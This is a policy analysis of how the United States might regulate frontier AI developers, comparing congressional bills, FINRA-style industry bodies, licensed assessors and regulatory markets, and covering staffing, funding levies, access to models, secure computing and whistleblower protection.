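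Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The concern is fair, since a leading company is proposing rules for its own industry. But regulatory capture usually burdens an incumbent's smaller rivals, whereas a compulsory delay would restrict the companies with the strongest models most, including Anthropic. Exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for most of its duties, would address much of the remaining concern. Amodei opposes a general pause by the United States alone, but Newsweek reports that he would accept a verifiable, "truly global" pause that included China.

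### The next Congress

None of these bills has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act that month and, after the attack on Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on Obernolte's bill since it was referred to committee on the day he introduced it.

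Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

After the November elections, House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined Republican Nathaniel Moran to launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can build support for a bill but cannot approve one. Newsweek describes it as the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security of advanced AI.

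Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. A single committee could prevent bills from being split between committees, as happened when the FRONTIER Act went to two in the House at once. The atomic energy committee knew its subject well, but it became one of nuclear power's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

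## Could an industry-funded body do the work under government supervision?

The leading bills in Congress would all put a government department in charge. In the summer of 2026 several AI companies, and reportedly the US treasury secretary, preferred a private regulator, known as a self-regulatory organisation, that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

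### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company, but federal law makes membership compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public. It has more than 3,000 member firms and about 4,000 staff. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

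FINRA writes rules that brokers must follow on matters such as keeping records and treating customers fairly. A major change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

Suppose FINRA's examiners visit a brokerage and find that nobody checks whether its brokers make needless trades to earn commission. FINRA's rules require firms to have a system for supervising staff, so FINRA can bring a case before a disciplinary panel, which usually consists of a hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

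FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Ten come from the industry, one is the chief executive and the rest represent the public. The public majority exists to stop brokers from controlling their own regulator.

### What became of the AI proposals

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the idea of a FINRA for AI in April. He argued that a company that spends longer on safety tests loses customers to rivals that don't, and that making the rules compulsory for every developer would remove that disadvantage. In his plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major developer except xAI, would write and enforce the rules, and a new federal agency would supervise it. If a model scored above a set limit on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run more tests before release. The forum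 could suspend the model if the developer skipped them.

In June Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed the same structure with much lighter early duties. Each developer would hire an audit firm once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to the findings before the report became final, and the report would go only to the new body. Testing models against common standards would come later. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objected that the company was "helping define what counts as an AI problem", since the new body would cover only national security and public safety risks from the most advanced models.

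Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a body that would test the models, with help from the US national laboratories. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

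The voluntary stage would cover biological as well as cyber risks, but it would otherwise add little to the White House scheme, which already gives officials up to 30 days. The proposal's value therefore depends on the move to compulsory testing, and Hassabis did not say when that would happen or who would decide. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

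Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a similar body under the SEC, and that Susie Wiles was reviewing it at the White House. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear what tests the plan would require or who would pay. The idea had unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's version "thoughtful", and even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation.

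Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but by late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The pact that six companies signed with Trump in September includes independent reviewers, as Google had suggested, but creates no organisation to receive their reports. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the new body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*), but in early December the body did not exist, and neither Thomas's design nor Google's had become law.

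A stock exchange has since proposed a smaller version. American exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, so they can write rules for their listed companies, with SEC approval. On 1 December Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced proposed rules that would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year, with public reporting. But companies choose where to list, and very few have chosen this exchange. A developer that disliked the rules could list on Nasdaq instead, whereas a stockbroker has no alternative to FINRA.

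### Licensed assessors that compete for clients

Governments could instead license several private assessors and let developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would create an Under Secretary for AI security, would have the Commerce Department license these assessors as "independent verification organisations". Each of the largest developers would have to hire one.

The assessor would see the company's unredacted records and judge whether its safety framework, management and safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk. It would not certify that a particular model is safe. Every six months it would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. That is an advantage over Google's plan, under which a company could fix a year-old security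 failure just before the auditor finished the report. Smaller frontier developers would only need an audit checking that they had followed their own frameworks, and the auditor would not need a licence.

King also identifies a gap in who must hire an assessor. The duty applies only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research and still be exempt if it sold nothing.

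The academic version of this idea is called a regulatory market. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. Licensed private regulators would work out which tests and safeguards achieve that outcome, and compete to sell their services to developers. Each developer would have to stay in good standing with one of these regulators.

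| | FINRA-style body (Thomas) | Assessors under the FRONTIER Act | Regulatory market (Hadfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The developer, within federal minimum rules | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set the details |
| Who checks compliance | The body's examiners | An assessor that the developer chooses | A private regulator that the developer chooses |
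| Who pays | The industry | The developer | Mainly the developer |
| If the developer does badly | More tests, fines or suspension of the model | Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Penalties for losing good standing |
| If the checker does badly | The supervisor can overrule or punish it | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a poor assessment would not by itself take a model off the market. The bill also leaves assessors to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Hadfield would give to government.

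Both versions rely on competition to produce better tests. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, says the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that rival verifiers could keep improving their methods. This is plausible, since nobody yet has a reliable way to test frontier models. But competition also rewards assessors for pleasing their clients. King says no developer would want an assessor with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. A lenient assessor could be quick and cheap, so the threat of losing the licence would have to keep assessors strict.

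Government would then need to know when an assessor had been too lenient. Regulators of self-driving cars could count crashes, but nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether an assessor's tests were good enough. Thomas objects that officials would have to run their own tests, duplicating the assessors' work. Hadfield accepts that her model depends entirely on government's ability to regulate the private regulators, but she expects this to be easier than regulating developers, partly because there would be fewer private regulators than developers. In frontier AI the difference would be small, since officials might have to oversee four assessors instead of eight developers.

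Each assessment firm would also depend on very few clients. Suppose that each of eight developers needs 20 full-time assessors at $500,000 a year each. The market would be worth $80 million a year, enough for four firms of 40 people. But each firm would have only two clients, and losing one would halve its income. If Commerce revoked one firm's licence, the other three would have to find 40 more specialists at short notice, so officials would be reluctant to do it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had far more clients and still gave generous ratings to the companies that paid them.

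One remedy is for government to assign the assessors and collect the fees. The US Senate voted for something similar for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law required only a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. Assigned assessors would have less reason to be lenient but also less reason to innovate, and innovation is the main attraction of a market.

### Speed, pay and expertise

Some supporters of private regulation begin by pointing to the weakness of public bodies. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems cannot detect the risks of highly capable models or judge whether developers have dealt with them, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

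A private body could pay much more than a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, roughly six times the top technical salary in CAISI's hiring plan. Congress could allow an agency to pay as much, but Thomas points out that it has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations that are free to. Developers could also lend staff to the committees that draft the rules.

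An industry-funded body could also act faster than a government department. Suppose every new model starts getting full marks on a standard test of hacking ability, so the test no longer shows which ones are dangerous. Under FINRA's procedure for minor changes, the body could replace the test that week, and the supervisor could object afterwards. A department that had to invite public comment and wait for White House review would probably need at least several months, about as long as developers take to release another model.

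These are real advantages, but a fast process helps only if the people in charge of it want stricter rules. Thomas recognises that companies might write one set of rules that meets the legal minimum and then stop. He would let the supervisor ask the body for a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. This power is probably the most important part of his design, but it means the government would still need people who can write good technical rules, or at least recognise inadequate ones.

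### FINRA's record

Critics of industry-funded regulators can point to FINRA's history. In 1994 economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The dealers had great influence over FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, which policed them. After the scandal, the SEC required the NASD to have more public members on its board.

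Neither FINRA nor its predecessor, the NASD, caught Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme and had served on the NASD's board. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings for years, so private and public supervision both failed.

More recent critics say FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considers its fines too low, because some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors.

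Self-regulatory organisations also have critics on the right. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing them, on the ground that they are unaccountable private bodies exercising government powers. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), also in the Examiner, argued that such a body might nonetheless suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rule-making.

FINRA bars well over 100 people from the industry in a typical year. Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared the model with alternatives and concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC's opinion carries some weight, but the agency is hardly neutral, because it supervises the current system and would have to replace it.

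Even the public majority on FINRA's board may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on a small website, says that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of the seats. If that is right, the main protection against industry capture depends on whoever runs the SEC. A law creating an AI body should itself set the make-up of the board.

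### Too few members

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. This would make them easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000, and a fraudster could not hide among them as Madoff did. But FINRA can expel a brokerage without most investors noticing. An AI body that expelled OpenAI or Google would cut off a service that hundreds of millions of people use, so its members would doubt it would ever expel them.

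Thomas thinks each company would want the body to investigate its rivals. That may be so, but each would know that the body would investigate it too. The companies are also not fully independent of one another, since Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Competitors that meet to discuss when to release products would normally risk breaking antitrust law, so Congress would have to exempt these meetings. A safety exemption would need narrow wording, or the companies could use it to protect their market.

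Thomas's original plan gave every company a board seat. In his July article he replaced this with elected industry seats and a small majority of independent members. However, an independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. This would let the industry members block candidates they consider unqualified, but also candidates they expect to be strict.

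He also proposed funding the body through a charge on computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its income. Much of the charge would fall on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing power and also build advanced models or own stakes in companies that do. They could probably pass on the cost, but they would remain the body's largest sources of money.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes a more thorough separation. Industry could pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what counts as safe. Public-interest institutions would test the models, and developers would commit to several years of both funding and access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. The proposal would make capture harder, but it leaves open who would provide the funding that can't come from industry.

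In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role and public authorities should stay in overall charge. The evidence from FINRA supports that division. A private body could draft technical rules and run routine tests well, but government should set the acceptable level of risk, control the board's rules and keep the power to stop a model.

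### How much power can a private body have?

American constitutional law also allows a private body to help regulate an industry only if a public authority stays in control, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised system in which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided.

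Courts still disagree about how much control the government must keep. Congress assigned a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing under the FTC's supervision. In 2022 a federal appeals court objected that the FTC could reject those rules but not rewrite them, and Congress amended the law within weeks. In 2024 the same court found that the authority had too much freedom to enforce the rules, though other appeals courts had upheld the law. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts in 2025.

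The most relevant case for FINRA involves Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered its expulsion for charging customers excessive fees and misusing their money. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing the same conduct and started a fast-track case that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA's proceeding continue and did not rule on whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

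An AI body would face this problem in an emergency. Suppose its testers discover on a Friday evening that a model already on sale gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and the body orders the developer to shut it down. If the model is the developer's main product, the company's lawyers could cite *Alpine* and ask a judge to block the order until the government had reviewed it. The supervisor would need staff who could check the finding that night. It would be safer for the government to issue the order, using the private body's evidence. Thomas's later design moves towards this by leaving suspensions after release mainly to the supervisor.

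The same cases also weaken Thomas's argument that a private board would be protected from presidents, who can dismiss the heads of most regulatory agencies since *Trump v. Slaughter*. One of the *Alpine* judges thought that FINRA's hearing officers probably exercise executive power without the presidential control that the Constitution requires. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and so opposes copying it for AI. The more orders and penalties an AI board could impose, the more it would resemble the agencies whose independence the Supreme Court has just ended.

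An executive order could not create a full equivalent of FINRA. The SEC's power over self-regulatory organisations comes from securities law, which covers brokers and exchanges, and courts would be unlikely to extend it to AI models. Only Congress can make developers join and pay fees, give the body's rules the force of law, and grant a lasting antitrust exemption.

Thomas suggests starting with voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor agreements among companies and protects participants from antitrust claims. The government could then buy only from companies that followed the standards. This could start the testing, but a developer could still leave the agreement when a rule became expensive.

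Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would face less legal risk, because they would report their opinions and leave any order to the commerce secretary. A regulatory market would give private regulators more power. If a developer needed a private regulator's approval to sell its model, a refusal could shut the developer out of the market as completely as expulsion by FINRA, so the law would need to provide a quick appeal to a public official.

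## How can a new body get the people, money and access it needs?

Even if a private body wrote the technical rules and ran routine tests, officials would still have to check its work and issue urgent orders. A government therefore has to recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more, fund them for years and get them access to the companies' systems. Most remedies are familiar from other fields, and most need a change in the law.

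### Pay, hiring and borrowed staff

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have let the commerce secretary pay CAISI's specialists up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. CAISI's parent, NIST, already has a special power to hire up to 15 technical experts, and the draft would have removed that limit. Obernolte also tried to lift the limit in his separate CAISI bill but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call.

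Higher pay would cost little compared with the rest of the budget. Raising the salaries of 40 evaluators from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, to $290,000 would add about $3.8 million a year. A salary of $290,000 is still far below what AI companies pay, but UK AISI has recruited well with a ceiling of about $195,000. Higher pay would probably matter most for a few senior researchers whose presence attracts others.

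Direct hiring lets an agency offer someone a job without first ranking every applicant. An ordinary US federal appointment takes about 100 days on average. In late 2023 the government's personnel office allowed direct hiring for several kinds of AI job, and agencies hired more than 200 AI specialists over the following year. Keeping them was harder, because new federal employees usually spend a year or two on probation, with little protection against dismissal. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed thousands of probationary employees. A law creating a new body could protect its specialists against dismissal from their first day.

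Fixed terms suit people who want to serve for a while and then return to research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has for decades usually hired its programme managers for three to five years. If 40 evaluators each served four years, about ten would leave every year. If each post stayed empty for three months, the body would lose about 6% of its evaluators' time, which is tolerable. But a legal case can outlast an evaluator's term, so permanent staff should run cases and keep records.

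A new body can also borrow people. IFP suggests loans from other agencies and assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which last up to two years and can be extended to four. Universities, non-profit organisations and state governments can lend staff under that law, but AI companies cannot. IFP considers such loans a stopgap that would provide too few people for even its minimal version of CAISI.

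The Defense Department's exchange programme accepts company employees but bars them from seeing information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Under a similar rule, an engineer on loan from Google could help design a test of hacking ability but could not see how OpenAI's model performed on it.

### Conflicts of interest

US officials who must sell their shares in companies they judge can postpone capital gains tax by reinvesting the money in government bonds or broad funds, though this doesn't make up for the gains they miss by selling. Shares in a private company may also be impossible to sell until the company allows it. Until then, a newly hired evaluator with such shares could work on other developers' models.

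People also leave for industry. Since 2005, senior US bank examiners who leave the government have had to wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. The same rule would suit AI, because much of an evaluator's knowledge of a company's unreleased models would be out of date after a year. A ban on joining any developer would be too broad, since it would deter the researchers whom fixed terms are meant to attract. The body could pay leavers their salary while they wait. If ten people left each year on salaries of $290,000, this would cost $2.9 million a year.

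Some evidence suggests that moves to industry do less damage than people fear. A 2015 study of SEC lawyers found that those who later joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. That is a reason to keep bans on such moves short, though an evaluator hoping for a job at one developer has a stronger motive to be lenient than a lawyer who can choose among hundreds of firms.

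### Appropriations, fees and levies

Annual funding from a legislature keeps a regulator independent of industry but exposes it to politics. The US administration can also reallocate existing money itself. IFP points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $84 million IFP recommends would use just under a tenth of the flexible part. But NIST's other laboratories would lose that money, and the next commerce secretary could reverse the move.

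Fees paid by developers are steadier, but a US agency normally has to hand any money it collects to the Treasury unless Congress lets the agency keep it. The June draft would have let CAISI charge large developers and licensed assessors up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without an annual vote.

New York's regulation of cryptocurrency shows why the original law should include the power to charge firms for their oversight. The state's Department of Financial Services began licensing crypto firms in 2015, but it could recover its costs only from companies it regulated under banking and insurance law, according to *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 102.1*. The legislature did not extend this power to crypto firms until 2022.

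The state's RAISE Act avoids that mistake. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, large developers will share all the direct and indirect costs of the department's new AI office, and a developer that doesn't pay its share may not operate a frontier model in the state. But the Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so the preparations need other funding. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September, nine months after Hochul signed the Act.

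A levy also needs a formula. Suppose a regulator costs $100 million a year and oversees eight developers, which together spend $100 billion a year on developing AI. The largest spends $30 billion and the smallest $1.5 billion.

| Formula | Largest developer pays | Smallest developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $12.5 million (0.04% of its AI spending) | $12.5 million (0.83%) |
| In proportion to AI spending | $30 million (0.10%) | $1.5 million (0.10%) |
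| $2 million each, the rest in proportion to spending | $27.2 million (0.09%) | $3.3 million (0.22%) |

The last formula seems the fairest, because even a small developer takes a minimum amount of work to oversee. AI spending is a better basis than revenue, since a company that sells nothing can still train a dangerous model. Officials applying the FRONTIER Act would need spending figures anyway to decide which developers fall into its upper tiers.

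These sums are too small to be a serious burden, but the regulator would depend heavily on one payer. If the levy were purely proportional and the largest developer left the country, the other seven would see their bills rise by 43%. The regulator's income would be safe only if the law fixed the formula and required the companies to cover the whole cost. The companies should not be able to bargain over the levy the way drug companies bargain over their fees with the FDA every five years. A reserve worth six months' spending, $50 million in this example, would let the regulator keep paying its staff while a large developer disputed its bill in court.

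Billing can be simple. New York sends each crypto firm four estimated bills a year, then a fifth that adjusts the total to match the actual cost, according to Dodd Frank Update. If the AI regulator in the example spent only $90 million, the largest developer would get $3 million back under the proportional formula.

A levy doesn't stop a director from weakening the regulator, as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law could make collection automatic and require the body to test a minimum number of models each year, which would at least give a court clear duties to enforce.

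Congress could also create a foundation through which companies and charities pay for some of NIST's work. IFP sees this as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships, and wants ordinary appropriations to pay for CAISI's core work. That division is sensible, because a developer that paid for particular tests could favour the ones its models pass.

### What the cost estimates buy

The main American cost estimates cover different amounts of work. The highest comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal to enlarge CAISI.

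| Proposal | Cost per year | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill (H.R. 9363) | $20 million, 2027–2032 | CAISI in law, with less money than IFP's minimum |
| IFP, "limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests of new American and foreign models, baseline standards, two industry meetings a year |
| IFP, "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Wider and more frequent tests, work with intelligence agencies, a full role in international standards |
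| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a highly secure computing centre, safety research, emergency warnings to the president |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, 2027–2029, plus fees | Testing and standards, licensing private assessors, reviewing their findings and incident reports |

About $52 million of IFP's larger budget goes to four jobs: $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The rest pays for managers, support staff, other overheads, contractors and computing. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, $52 million would employ about 150 people, the top of the federation's range. IFP's total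 is much lower than the federation's highest figure, probably because it doesn't include a dedicated secure computing centre for CAISI or a large research programme.

Both think tanks estimated the cost of an institute that tests and advises. The Federation of American Scientists proposes only that the White House study whether CAISI needs legal powers to compel evidence or get access to models. A regulator would also need inspectors, investigators and lawyers. Suppose it kept two inspectors at each of eight developers and employed 40 lawyers and investigators. At $350,000 each, these 56 people would cost about $20 million, raising IFP's estimate from $84 million to $104 million. The June draft's $100 million a year is therefore a reasonable budget for a small regulator that doesn't build its own secure centre.

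But the draft only authorised that money, and Congress would still have had to provide it in a spending law. The section on CAISI would also have expired after three years, about when the new staff would have become fully useful. Obernolte called the $20 million in H.R. 9363 "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that amendment too, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

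### Access to models, documents and staff

A right of access should cover the model, the people who built it and the company's internal records. Records contain only what someone wrote down, while an engineer may know which tests the company abandoned and why. Developers should also have to preserve logs and old versions of a model, because a company that updates its model every week could otherwise overwrite the evidence.

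The FRONTIER Act has most of the wording needed to guarantee access, but it gives access rights to private assessors. The largest developers would have to give assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Assessors would have to describe any important restriction on their access in their reports. Congress could extend the same rights to the Under Secretary by adding a sentence or two.

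The bill's rules for ordinary compliance auditors are weaker. A developer could make them read everything on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. An inspector could work under those conditions for a day, but without copies the government could not easily prove a violation in court.

Companies reasonably worry about secrecy, since a leak from a regulator could give a rival years of research. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and a new body could also let only the staff working on a case see its files.

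The June draft went too far in protecting companies. It would have barred federal and state governments from using information a developer gave CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerned. If a developer gave CAISI test results showing that a model could help make a pathogen, officials could not have relied on those results to restrict the model. Read literally, the ban might also have covered private assessors' reports, although under another clause CAISI's director was to refer problems in those reports to the Attorney General.

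Aviation has a better version of this protection. Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally does not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes. An AI law could likewise protect developers that volunteer reports of near misses, while still letting officials act on accidents and on any information they obtain by compulsion.

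Regulators also need a secure way to receive and share these reports. Every three months, each large developer will send New York's office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use. That would save years of building a new system, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

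### Secure computing

The Federation of American Scientists wants a small government computing centre for tests that require a copy of the model's weights. The centre would be disconnected from other networks and built to "Security Level 5", the highest level in a scheme by the research organisation RAND. That level is designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive tests would run at the Energy Department's laboratories.

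The federation cites an estimate that such a centre needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips, a tiny fraction of what developers use for training. Even at $50,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, so most of the set-up cost is probably for security. The security cost is uncertain because no existing data centre, including the AI companies' own, is secure enough, according to some researchers the federation cites. If the centre is late, officials will have to test the most dangerous models on the developers' own servers. They could at least copy the EU's rule that lets regulators make a company switch off its logging.

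### Evaluators inside companies, and whistleblowers

Placing evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, would be fairly cheap. Two evaluators at each of eight developers would cost about $5.6 million a year at IFP's rate. American bank supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In them, some of her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge the bank. Evaluators inside an AI company should therefore report to managers outside it and rotate between developers.

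Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from inspectors. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2011, so rewards bring in useful evidence. Rewards would work less well in AI at first, because there may be no large fines to share for years.

Protection from retaliation matters more. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and it dropped the terms only after the press reported them. A law should cancel any contract that stops someone from reporting a danger to the regulator. The June draft had a section protecting AI whistleblowers, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan doesn't list one. California's protections would probably survive that bill, because the state laws it would override are those on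 transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

### The first two years

The order in which a government builds the body matters because some powers are useful immediately and others depend on technical work. This schedule assumes that the law has passed and covers eight developers, and that a public testing institute already exists.

| Months | Powers that begin | Staff by the end | Main work |
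|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Registration, incident reports, preservation of records, access to models, emergency stop orders | 30 | Borrow evaluators from the institute; open confidential reporting channels; rehearse an emergency |
| 7–12 | The levy; inspections | 70 | Place evaluators at the largest developers; test new models with existing methods; publish draft rules |
| 13–18 | Detailed rules on safety frameworks; licences for private assessors | 110 | Carry out full inspections; start building the secure centre |
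| 19–24 | Penalties for breaking the detailed rules | 150 | Bring the first cases; revise the tests; invite an outside review |

A new body needs emergency powers first because a dangerous model may appear before the rules are ready. Its first hires should therefore include evaluators who can judge a warning, someone to run incident response and lawyers who can defend an order in court. The detailed rules can wait until officials have seen how several companies test their models.

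If each person costs $350,000 and staff numbers rise steadily between these points, salaries and overheads would come to about $11 million in the first year and $39 million in the second. A new body could not spend $100 million on staff in its first year, however much Congress gave it. Unspent money should stay available for later years, as it would have under the June draft, so that officials can put it towards the secure centre.

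The Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar order. Work on the centre's design and purchasing would start in the first six months because it takes longest. Construction would begin after 12 to 18 months, and full capacity would follow soon after month 18, which is optimistic for a building that needs new security research. The federation hoped CAISI would reach full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI still has its old budget.

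Even a modest schedule can be tight, as New York's shows. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, little more than six weeks before it takes effect. By then the Department of Financial Services had opened registration. Registration is a sensible first task because the department can register developers without being able to test their models.

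Contractors can do much of the technical work, such as building test environments, supplying specialist hackers, running biology experiments and constructing the secure centre. IFP sets aside about 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, which may be too little in the first two years, when the body has few evaluators of its own. Contractors also need conflict-of-interest rules, because many of them work for developers.

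US procurement rules already reserve "inherently governmental" decisions for officials. For AI, those decisions should include how much risk is acceptable, whether a developer has complied, who gets a licence, and when to fine a company or stop a model. The FRONTIER Act broadly divides responsibility this way. A private assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and only the secretary could issue an order. Three days is too long to wait if a model is already attacking other companies' networks, so the assessor should have to call at once and send the full evidence later.

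### Using AI to do the work

AI tools could considerably ease the shortage of evaluators. AI agents can write much of the software for a test and do much of the reading afterwards. In the earlier example of a testing institute, each evaluation took 30 person-weeks, and the institute needed 40 people when four models arrived together. If software and reading took up 22 of those 30 person-weeks, and AI cut that time by three-quarters, each evaluation would take 13.5 person-weeks and 18 people could handle the busiest month.

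The remaining eight weeks would be harder to save, because staff spend them deciding what the results mean. An official who stops a model has to explain the reasons to a judge, and cannot simply cite another model's recommendation. Developers will have the same tools, so they may release models more often and send longer safety documents, which would use up some of the time saved.

The companies under supervision also make the best tools. When Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos in June, any evaluator who relied on them would have been unable to work. A regulator that used one company's model to examine a rival's would also have to keep the rival's secrets from that company. The access law could deal with both problems by requiring developers to supply models that run on government machines and that the developers cannot switch off.

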